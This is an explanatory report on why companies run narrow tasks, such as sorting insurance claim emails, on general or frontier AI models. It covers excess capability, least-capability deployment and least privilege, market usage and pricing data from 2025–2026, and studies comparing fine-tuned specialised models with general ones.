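# Why general AI models are used for narrow tasks, and what that does to risk

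## What does it mean to use a general model for a narrow task?

Many companies and public bodies give routine, well-defined jobs to AI models that can do far more than those jobs require. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and will attempt almost any task described to it in words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The alternative is a task-specific (or specialised) model, which has been trained, fine-tuned or cut down to do one bounded task. The choice affects cost, accuracy and upkeep. It also affects risk, because a general model that sorts letters has the same abilities as the copy that writes software or answers questions about chemistry.

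Suppose an insurer needs to sort claim emails into twelve categories, such as a new motor claim, water damage at home, a missing document or a complaint about a refused payout. The category determines which team of claims handlers deals with the email. The software only has to give each email one of the twelve labels.

### Four ways to sort the emails

The oldest method is to train a classifier from scratch. Staff label a large set of past emails by hand, and an engineer trains a model that takes the text of an email and outputs a score for each of the twelve categories. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the correct category gets the highest score as often as possible. The insurer is then the developer (the organisation that trains the model), the host (the organisation whose computers run it) and the deployer (the organisation that puts it to work in a product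 or process). The claims handlers are the users. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study centred on policing, that the work of building such a tool also makes it checkable, because the developer has to define the task and collect correct answers, and can therefore count the errors.

The insurer could instead download a small open model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the task, such as past emails paired with their categories. If the insurer has few labelled emails, it can use distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In the standard version, which Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) use in *On the creation of narrow AI*, training reduces the difference between the probabilities that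 the large "teacher" and the small "student" assign to each possible output. When the insurer fine-tunes an outside developer's model, the two organisations share the developer's role, since each did part of the training. Michaud and colleagues observe that most domain-specific models are now general models with extra training.

The remaining methods need no training. The insurer writes a prompt that describes the twelve categories, adds the email, and sends the text to a general model through an API, an interface to a model on someone else's computers. The reply contains the label. The seller charges for each token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, in both the input (instructions and email) and the output. The insurer can use a frontier model or a mid-tier one, which is cheaper and less capable than its developer's best model.

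*Classification with Claude* (Doyle, 2024), a guide on the website of the AI developer Anthropic, describes almost the same case. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper general models, to sort insurance support tickets into ten categories. With only the category descriptions in the prompt, the model labelled 74% of 68 test tickets correctly. The guide reports accuracy above 95% when each prompt also includes up to five similar tickets with their correct labels, drawn from a pool of 68, and the model reasons before answering. Because the test was small and another Claude model made up the tickets, these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on real tickets, but better evidence of how little a deployer has to prepare.

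Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a companion guide, recommends a general model over a traditional classifier when labelled examples are scarce, categories are likely to change, or customers write in several languages. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells general models. However, the guide recommends Haiku for ticket routing because of its speed and cost, and mentions a larger model only for harder cases, such as those that involve very many categories or require deep expertise.

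The insurer's engineers can switch from a mid-tier model to a frontier model by changing one line in Doyle's code, the line that names the model. The prompt, the form and the queue stay the same.

| Method | Who trains the model | Who runs it | What the insurer supplies | What else the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained from scratch | The insurer | The insurer | A large set of labelled emails and an engineer | Almost nothing |
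| Small open model, fine-tuned | An outside developer, then the insurer | The insurer, perhaps on rented servers | Labelled emails, or labels from a larger model | Often some of what the original model could do |
| Mid-tier general model, by API | An outside developer | The developer or a cloud company | A prompt and a few dozen labelled emails | Write, translate, program, advise |
| Frontier model, by API | An outside developer | The developer or a cloud company | The same | The same, at the highest level available |

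The insurer is the deployer in every row. There may also be a company between the model's developer and the insurer, such as a software firm that builds a claims tool on somebody else's model and sells it to insurers. That firm is a "downstream provider" under the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act's term "provider" is broader than "developer" because it also covers an organisation that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so an insurer that builds its own sorter can be both provider and deployer.

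### Narrow tasks, narrow products and narrow models

When people call a system "narrow", they often don't make clear whether they mean the task, the product or the model. The insurer's task is narrow because each email only needs one of twelve labels. The product may look narrow too, if the handlers see a form with a single button marked "Sort". How narrow the model is depends on the range of things it can do, so a frontier model is still general when it is used for this task through this form.

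Relins and Birks argue that, for governance, the distinction between narrow and general AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They reason that a general model brings its open-ended output, learned bias and ability to produce plausible justifications into every tool that contains it, including tools that appear purpose-built. They apply the same rule to chains of software, so even if a general model only extracts details from free text for an ordinary classifier to use, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose when checking its safety.

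The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* similarly distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI system built on it. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently do many different kinds of task, however its provider sells or releases it. The system has an "intended purpose", which comes from what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The insurer's sorter can therefore have one modest intended purpose even though it contains a general-purpose model.

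The software around the model still matters a good deal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools. If the insurer's software discards every reply that is not one of the twelve labels, nobody can use the form to learn chemistry. If the model can also open customer files and send email, it can do much more. The rule that Relins and Birks propose is a good guide to what is inside a product, but it indicates only roughly how much harm the product could do.

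### Size, generality and autonomy

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines generality as breadth, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. It treats performance on any given task separately, as depth. Breadth therefore depends on the target. A model that will attempt anything but does most of it badly looks very general at a low target and much less so at a high one.

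How well an AI system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do can vary independently. Morris and colleagues rated software that detects abusive comments as narrow but "competent", meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult at that task. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", because on most tasks it did about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Frontier models have improved enormously since then, but the distinction between performance and range does not depend on these ratings.

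Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme offers only two values for breadth, narrow and general, and propose a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related one; at level 3, it works across several different domains; at level 5, it covers every human cognitive task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, presents both schemes together. The graded scale suits the insurer's case better because a small model fine-tuned on claim emails may fall between the extremes.

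Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, separately from generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 for both. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, gets 1 for generality, the lowest score of any working system. These scores are the researchers' own judgements of systems that are now old, but they show that these properties vary independently.

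A model's size is the number of weights it has, which largely determines how much computing power it needs. Size is separate from generality. The small open model that the insurer downloads is general before anyone fine-tunes it, and a large model can be specialised. Greater size also does not by itself make a model more autonomous. A frontier model that only returns labels has very little autonomy until somebody connects it to the payment system.

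### Excess capability and least-capability deployment

Excess capability is what a deployed model can do that its task does not require. Michaud and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, which contain a large amount of knowledge that programming doesn't require; the best models at mathematics and code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. The insurer's classifier, built from scratch, has almost no excess capability, while a frontier model doing the same job has a vast amount.

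The boundary between needed and excess abilities is harder to draw than the definition suggests. Sorting claim emails takes some medical vocabulary, some knowledge of cars and plumbing, and perhaps a reading knowledge of several languages. The task requires these abilities even if the specification doesn't list them. The boundary also moves when the task changes, so if the insurer later wants drafts of replies, the ability to write is no longer excess. Calling an ability excess doesn't imply that it is harmful, since the term covers knowledge of Roman history as well as the ability to find security holes in software.

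Least-capability deployment means using the least capable model that does the task to the required standard. In practice the insurer would fix a standard, say 95% of labels correct, test several models on past emails that played no part in training, and pick the weakest one that passes. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, state a version of this idea mathematically, for a single model whose capability a deployer can turn up or down for each request:

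$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)] \ge u_0$$

Here *x* is a request, such as one email, and *g(x)* is the capability setting that the decision rule *φ* assigns to it. *y* is the model's output at that setting, *r* is the score, from 0 to 1, and *u*₀ is the required average score. The deployer looks for the rule with the lowest average setting that still gives an average score of at least *u*₀.

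A deployer who applies this formula to models on the market faces two difficulties. First, the formula assumes that settings run in order from weak to strong, which Rauba and colleagues can arrange because they design the settings. Separate models are harder to rank. One may be better at chemistry and another at code, which leaves it unclear which is "less capable" in the sense that matters. Second, an average can hide the errors an insurer cares about most. A model could get 95% of labels right and still misfile most reports of fatal accidents, because there are few of them. A sensible standard would set a separate requirement for the categories where mistakes do the most damage.

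Relins and Birks recommend "technological parsimony", which is close to least-capability deployment. They say public bodies should prefer a narrow tool where it can solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it are available, and should record their reasons when they choose a general model instead. The two ideas can lead to different conclusions. Moving the insurer's sorter from a frontier model to a mid-tier one is a step towards least capability but not towards parsimony, because the mid-tier model is also general.

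### The principle of least privilege, and where the analogy strains

The idea has a precursor in computer security, the principle of least privilege. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. Jerome Saltzer published five design principles from that work in 1974, and a year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975).

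Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that investigators have to examine after somebody misuses a privilege. They compare it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They use an airline to illustrate different levels of authority. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. Withholding the list from reservation agents ensures that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

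Much of this applies to the insurer. The sorter only has to read an email and write a label, so it doesn't need to open bank details or approve payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the principle to AI agents, meaning models that act through tools. It calls for limiting an agent to the minimum access necessary for its current task, and for explicit authorisation before it gains any more.

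Restricting a model's abilities is harder than restricting its permissions. Permissions are written down, so an administrator can read the list and remove one without affecting the others. A model's abilities emerge from training on broad data, and developers discover them afterwards by testing. The abilities also aren't stored in separate parts of the model. When Michaud and colleagues cut parts out of small experimental networks to keep one skill and remove another, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill with a little more training.

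Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that access should be off by default, with designers adding only what they can justify. They argued that a faulty rule for granting access tends to lock out someone, who then complains, while a faulty rule for refusing access tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed. A general model starts with all its capabilities available, and its developer then trains it to refuse certain requests, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

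Researchers disagree about what to do with the analogy. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that least privilege concerns actions and the authority behind them, so a separate program should enforce it by checking each tool call a model makes. This protects the insurer's payment system without changing the model's abilities. Rauba and colleagues want to apply the principle inside the model. They define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach, and they propose reducing it on demand. They report that this can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others, but it does not yet provide the control that a list of permissions would.

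The different meanings of "capability" add to the confusion. In "excess capability", the word refers to what a model is able to do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use something, so it is a kind of permission. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), which is about reducing the set of tools that an agent can see, the word refers to those tools.

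Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design breaks one, the designers should review it carefully and either deal with the problem or satisfy themselves that it is unimportant. Least-capability deployment makes most sense as the same kind of warning. An insurer that runs its email sorter on a frontier model has not necessarily made a mistake, but it should be able to explain why a weaker model would not be good enough.

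## How common is it to use frontier models for narrow tasks?

There is no good direct count of the narrow tasks that run on frontier models. The best evidence comes from records of which models companies use, how heavily they use them and what they pay. In these records, most use is of models well below the frontier, but in 2025 buyers kept moving to more capable models as prices fell, and many companies send nearly all their work to a single model.

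*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest analysis, and it uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API, and it publishes each model's price and the number of tokens it processes. The Azure data are daily records, from July 2023 to June 2025, of how much each business customer used each model. The paper compares models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. GPT-4, the leading model for about a year after its release in 2023, scores 0.24 on this index. The best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7.

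### Buyers spent price cuts on better models

The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly constant during 2025, at close to $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The models in use became more capable. If each token is given the score of the model that processed it, the median score rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December.

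Together, these three facts suggest that buyers used the savings from price cuts to buy better models. Suppose a company pays $1 per million tokens, and a year later an equally capable model costs 10 cents. If the company switched to that model, its average price would fall to 10 cents. If it still pays $1, it must be using something more expensive. The extra money could have bought speed or a trusted brand, but the rising median score indicates that much of it bought capability. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis draw this conclusion in the 2026 version of the paper, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They write that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", in a passage that the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* reproduces.

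Upgrading often may not be a deliberate choice. During this period, developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, seldom changed the price of an existing model. They tended to release its successor at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. A company that moves to each new model in a product line gets more capability for about the same price, whether or not its task has become harder. If the insurer's email sorter was already accurate enough, most of the capability it gains from the new model is excess.

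The median could also have risen without any company changing models. Programming uses more capable models than other work, so growth in programming's share of tokens would raise the median. The figures don't separate this effect from upgrading.

### Most use is below the frontier

The same data also suggest that companies don't use the best model for everything. Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's tokens by the score of the model that processed them. In December 2025, roughly nine in ten tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or lower, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The researchers infer that for many uses, a frontier model's extra capability does not justify its price.

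The capability of the models people used also varied a great deal by subject. In the month to early December 2025, programming requests went to models with an average score of 0.51, the highest of any category. The average was 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. People also used models well below the frontier for role-play, in which they converse with fictional characters. Programmers switched to new models quickly, moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 to 4 to 4.5 almost as soon as each appeared, while the most popular model for trivia and marketing was an older one that already had a newer version.

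Prices fit this pattern less neatly. Translation cost an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, as expected for a routine task, but legal requests averaged even less, at $0.16, although legal mistakes can be expensive. Search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank higher in search results, had the highest average, at $1.40. It is a fairly narrow commercial job, so narrow tasks sometimes run on expensive models.

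Models below the frontier can also have substantial excess capability. Translation had the lowest average score of any category, but that score was still higher than GPT-4's. Even the buyers who economised most typically used general-purpose models that would have been at the frontier two years earlier.

### Many companies rely on one model

The Azure records show little evidence that companies divide different kinds of work among several models, as one would expect if they matched models to tasks. In mid-2023, over 75% of firms used only one model in a given month, and by mid-2025 slightly more than half still did. Most firms that used at least two models did over 90% of their work with one of them, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms that used several models were trying out other models rather than assigning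 each task to the model that suited it.

A company that uses one model for everything has to choose one that can handle its hardest job, so its narrow tasks run on that model too. If the insurer picks a model to analyse disputed claims and then also uses it to sort emails, the email sorter has capabilities that were chosen for the claims work. The Azure data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they don't record what each firm was doing, and a firm with only one task would need only one model. A firm that uses one model for everything might also have chosen a cheap one rather than a frontier model.

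An earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models between January and April 2025. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others had substantial use. Shapes Inc, a chat app, relied mainly on two cheap and fast models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The two findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because an app's total combines the choices of many users, each of whom could stick to one model.

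Fradkin also found that buyers did not simply choose the model with the best benchmark score for its price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more heavily used than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without its reasoning mode, versus 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that benchmarks miss, or that branding and close integration with coding tools kept users loyal. A cheaper model that tests adequately on a narrow task will therefore not necessarily replace the one a deployer already uses.

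### Two measures of how buyers respond to price

If buyers respond strongly to price, cheaper models should draw work away from expensive ones. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Two studies of OpenRouter found very different elasticities because they measure different things.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Across models, total use rose only slightly as average cost per token fell. A 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of −0.05 to −0.07. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used roughly 1.5 times as much.

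This comparison is between different products, and the more expensive models tend to be better. Quality attracts users while price deters them, so the two effects can cancel out and leave a flat line. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret the line as evidence that demand is relatively insensitive to price, but they say they did not try to analyse causes. Their result shows that price alone is a poor guide to which models people use. It doesn't show how a particular buyer would react if a model became cheaper.

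Demirer and colleagues held the model constant. Several companies may host the same open model, each setting its own price, and OpenRouter lists them all. The researchers estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta \log P_{imt} + \text{controls} + \gamma_{mt} + \delta_{im} + \varepsilon_{imt}$$

where *Q* is the number of tokens that host *i* processed with model *m* on day *t*, and *P* is the host's price. The controls are the host's speed, its response delay and the length of text it accepts. The term *γ* removes anything that affected every host of the model on that day, such as a surge in its popularity, while *δ* removes lasting differences between hosts. What remains, *ε*, is unexplained variation. The estimate of *β*, the elasticity, is −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% can expect to process about 12% more tokens.

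Much of that increase may come from rival hosts of the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether buyers would change models. Some of it may not reflect buyers' decisions, because OpenRouter's software can choose the host, partly on price. The study also illustrates how quality can hide the effect of price, since the estimate shrank to −0.55 when the researchers left out the terms that account for differences between models and hosts.

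So customers (or the software acting for them) switch fairly readily between identical copies of a model, while price differences between models explain little about how much each is used. Neither elasticity measures how many deployers would move a narrow task from a frontier model to a weaker one if the price gap widened, the number that matters most here. Open models give a rough hint, since they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores but had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

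### The move to cheaper models in 2026

During 2026, companies began to pay more attention to cost. Some of the best data come from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company that also sells a tool for managing AI spending, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026, Ramp reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that its customers paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens, 41% below the March peak of $1.15. It attributed the growth in use to cheaper general models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet series and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Some businesses told Ramp they were setting company-wide defaults to steer staff away from frontier models.

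Ramp's average price fell 41% in six months, whereas OpenRouter's stayed level in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, since Ramp has different customers and counts the discounts that developers give for reused text, which OpenRouter's average leaves out. Still, the fall suggests that buyers were no longer spending all their savings from price cuts on better models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall partly to customers switching to cheaper models and partly to developers' price cuts. OpenAI, for instance, had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, which would lower the average even if no customer changed models.

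Sales of Anthropic's Fable 5 more clearly indicate that many buyers will not pay for the highest capability. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described it as the most capable and most expensive model on the market. A month after its release, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. The sample leaned towards technology companies, so Ramp expected take-up among businesses in general to be even lower.

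However, frontier models have kept a large share of the market. Ramp estimates that the models it counts as frontier, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol, processed 45% of tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August but up from the start of July. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that frontier models, which by then included OpenAI's Astra, took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Their share of spending is higher than their share of tokens because they cost more. Neither series shows a steady shift away from frontier models.

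Most of this spending is probably not on narrow tasks. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support is closer to the insurer's case, and its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian considers customer support a good candidate for cheaper and faster models, but this is a judgement about where the market is heading and doesn't show which models support teams use.

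Individual companies have reported larger changes. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that AT&T cut the cost of coding and some other AI tasks by up to 56% by using routers, software that chooses a model for each request, to send employees' queries to cheaper models. OpenRouter's automatic router, which lets users set the balance between cost and quality, picked the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and the much stronger GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time, according to 潘 (Pan), in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The software company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4, according to an announcement quoted in Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, a post on an investor's blog. Companies have more reason to publicise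 savings than failed attempts, so these cases show that such changes are possible but not how common they are.

These moves are also mostly from one general-purpose model to another, though there are some signs of demand for specialised products. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) lists both cheaper general models and models designed for specific business uses among the forces holding down AI spending.

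Changing models often takes much more work than editing the line of code that names the model, which helps explain why more companies haven't done it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year while keeping the rest of the application. Among these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was almost effortless. The survey covered all kinds of replacements, including upgrades, so it doesn't show how much work it takes to move to a weaker model in particular. But an insurer that launches its sorter on a frontier model and plans to switch to a cheaper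 one later should expect the switch to require extra engineering work.

### Tokens are not tasks

Nearly all these figures count tokens or dollars, which are poor measures of how many tasks a model performs. Suppose that sorting one claim email uses 1,000 tokens and a coding agent uses 5 million in a working session. The session then counts as much as 5,000 emails. If every insurer in the data moved its email sorting to a frontier model, the totals might hardly change. The share of tokens that go to frontier models could therefore overstate or understate the share of narrow tasks that run on them.

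The categories are also a poor guide to how narrow a task is, because they describe a request's subject. "Legal" could cover both a tool that attaches one of five labels to a contract and a long conversation about a lawsuit. The category names can also mislead about the subject. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 80% of the tokens in OpenRouter's science category concerned machine learning and AI, so the high scores for science are weak evidence about physics or biology. OpenRouter assigns the categories automatically to a sample of about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

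OpenRouter's customers are unusual as well. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its users are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent traffic. An established insurer is more likely to buy directly from a model developer or a cloud company, in which case it would not appear in this data. The Azure records probably include more such firms, but they end in June 2025 and mostly cover OpenAI's models.

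A representative survey avoids the problem of unusual customers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey and finds that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. This suggests that a typical adopter has only a few uses for AI, unlike the software companies that dominate the token counts. But the survey measures AI use by firm, business function and worker's task. To find out how often narrow tasks run on frontier models, a survey would also have to record which model is used for each task and whether the firm had tested a weaker one.

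## Do specialised models do narrow tasks as well as general ones?

When a deployer has plenty of labelled examples, a small specialised model usually does a narrow task at least as well as a general model that works from instructions alone. Its advantage shrinks when the categories mean what their names suggest, and the general model can do better on cases that were rare in the specialised model's training data. Two results from 2023 suggested the opposite and made many deployers wary of specialising.

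### GPT-4 against the finance and medical models

*BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) described a language model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained for finance. The model had 50 billion weights and was trained on general text and on financial documents that Bloomberg's analysts had collected over forty years. Wu and colleagues reported that it far outperformed existing models on financial tasks. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) listed those models as GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, all of them open. *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) reported that BloombergGPT did slightly worse on general tasks than larger models such as GPT-3 and PaLM.

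Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's general models on typical finance tasks. GPT-4 matched or beat BloombergGPT on several of them.

A second case soon followed in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues got GPT-4 to outperform medically tuned models on medical exam questions without changing its weights. They used a prompting method called Medprompt, in which they gave GPT-4 similar questions with their solutions, had it reason step by step, and chose its most common answer over several runs with the answer options in different orders.

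These results are weaker evidence about the insurer's email sorter than they seem. BloombergGPT specialised in an industry rather than a task, and about half of its training text was general. GPT-4 was also a stronger model overall, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialising. The finance result does show that a general model can soon overtake one that a company spent heavily to build for its field.

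Later medical evidence suggests that the workflow around a model can matter more than its speciality. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical model with 7 billion weights that averages 88% on standard medical tests but got only 24% of 915 difficult diagnostic cases right. Its score rose to 60% in a five-stage workflow that extracts the facts, searches the literature, lists candidate diagnoses, checks each against quotations from the case and then chooses one. That was 9 to 10 percentage points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper reports that the workflow can also correct frontier models' failures, so the result is better evidence for the workflow than for medical specialisation. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which developed the medical model.

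### Small tuned models against frontier models

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) studied relation extraction, a task much closer to the insurer's. A model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as "founded" or "was educated at", from a fixed list. They fine-tuned five small open models, with 360 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 200,000 examples each, and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They count both as frontier models, although Sonnet is one of Anthropic's cheaper lines.

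They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P*, precision, is the share of a model's reported relations that are correct. *R*, recall, is the share of the true relations that it finds. The highest-scoring tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 0.84 across seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopedia text. A tuned Qwen model with only half a billion weights averaged 0.83. Both general models did worse: GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly behind it at 0.66.

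The test conditions favoured the small models. GPT-5.4 and Claude received the list of permitted relations but no solved examples, and ran at default reasoning effort, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. The small models' scores above come from prompts with two solved examples. When Christou and Tsoumakas tuned and tested the small models without examples, the 3-billion-weight Llama kept most of its lead, scoring 0.82 and beating both general models on all seven benchmarks. The half-billion-weight Qwen fell to 0.71, only 2 points above GPT-5.4, so the examples account for most of its lead.

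The scoring also penalised any answer that didn't exactly match a label on the list. On two further benchmarks of biographical and literary text, about 13% of GPT-5.4's answers weren't on the list. A deployer could reduce such errors by forcing the model to choose a permitted label. The study didn't test the frontier models with examples and more reasoning, which could matter a great deal because both made a large difference in Anthropic's guide to sorting insurance tickets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

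### What labelled examples teach

In a broader comparison, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the model in each of 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers a multiple-choice question by giving a probability for every option. They gave Jev the papers' own definitions of the labels but no solved examples.

Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the published method had not been trained on the task's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

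Jev most often fell short because of unwritten rules about how to apply a label. In one collection of hateful posts, the labellers used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, when the correct number was 150. An insurer will have similar unwritten rules. Its staff may file every letter from a solicitor under "complaint about a refused payout", and a model given only the category's name can't take that into account.

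Writing the conventions down helps, but less than this explanation suggests. Adding sentences that stated them raised Jev's scores by 2.5 points on average, whereas a full automated search for better questions, using labelled examples, added 14.4 points. Some of the information in labelled examples is evidently hard to put into a sentence.

A deployer can close most of the gap without many examples. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 labelled examples for training and a separate set to choose between versions. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open general model, closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Searching for better questions, without changing Jev's weights, closed 72%, and fine-tuning much smaller text classifiers closed 59%. Adapting a fairly large general model to the task therefore worked better than starting with a small one.

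The researchers deliberately chose many hard cases, so 12 out of 46 is not an estimate for narrow tasks in general. Jev is also not a frontier model. On 22 of 30 test sets, it roughly matched or beat the general language models that the original papers prompted, but many of those models are now old.

General models do sometimes outperform specialised ones without being given examples. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared six ways of identifying Reddit posts from a forum about anxiety. A frontier model given only instructions scored highest, with an F1 of 0.846. A specialised model with 110 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of the Llama model above, came close at 0.831.

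### When the measure rewards smallness

Some comparisons combine accuracy with efficiency, which can decide the winner in advance. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, tested sixteen open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on five tasks. They reported that models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights had the best "performance-efficiency ratio" on every task. The ratio is

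$$\text{PER} = \sqrt[4]{A \times T \times M \times L}$$

where *A* is accuracy, *T* is the amount of work done per second on each processor, *M* reflects memory use and *L* reflects delay. Each term runs from 0 for the worst of the sixteen models to 1 for the best, so low memory use and short delays score highly.

Three of the four terms tend to favour small models whatever the task, and doubling the accuracy term, *A*, raises the ratio by only 19%. A model that is worst on any one term scores zero overall. Qwen2.5-72B used the most memory, so it scored zero on all five tasks, including two on which it was the most accurate.

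On school mathematics problems, the top-rated model answered 58% correctly with a ratio of 0.66, while Llama 3.1 70B answered 92% correctly with a ratio of 0.07. A deployer who needs correct answers would rank Llama higher.

The accuracy figures alone are more useful. Extra size helped a lot in mathematics but not in judging whether film reviews were positive, where the smallest model got 92% right and the largest 89%. These results aren't evidence about specialisation, however, because the study compared general models of different sizes and included no frontier model sold through an API.

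### The case for small models inside agents

An AI agent breaks a job into steps and calls a model for many of them. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that small models should handle most of these calls. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

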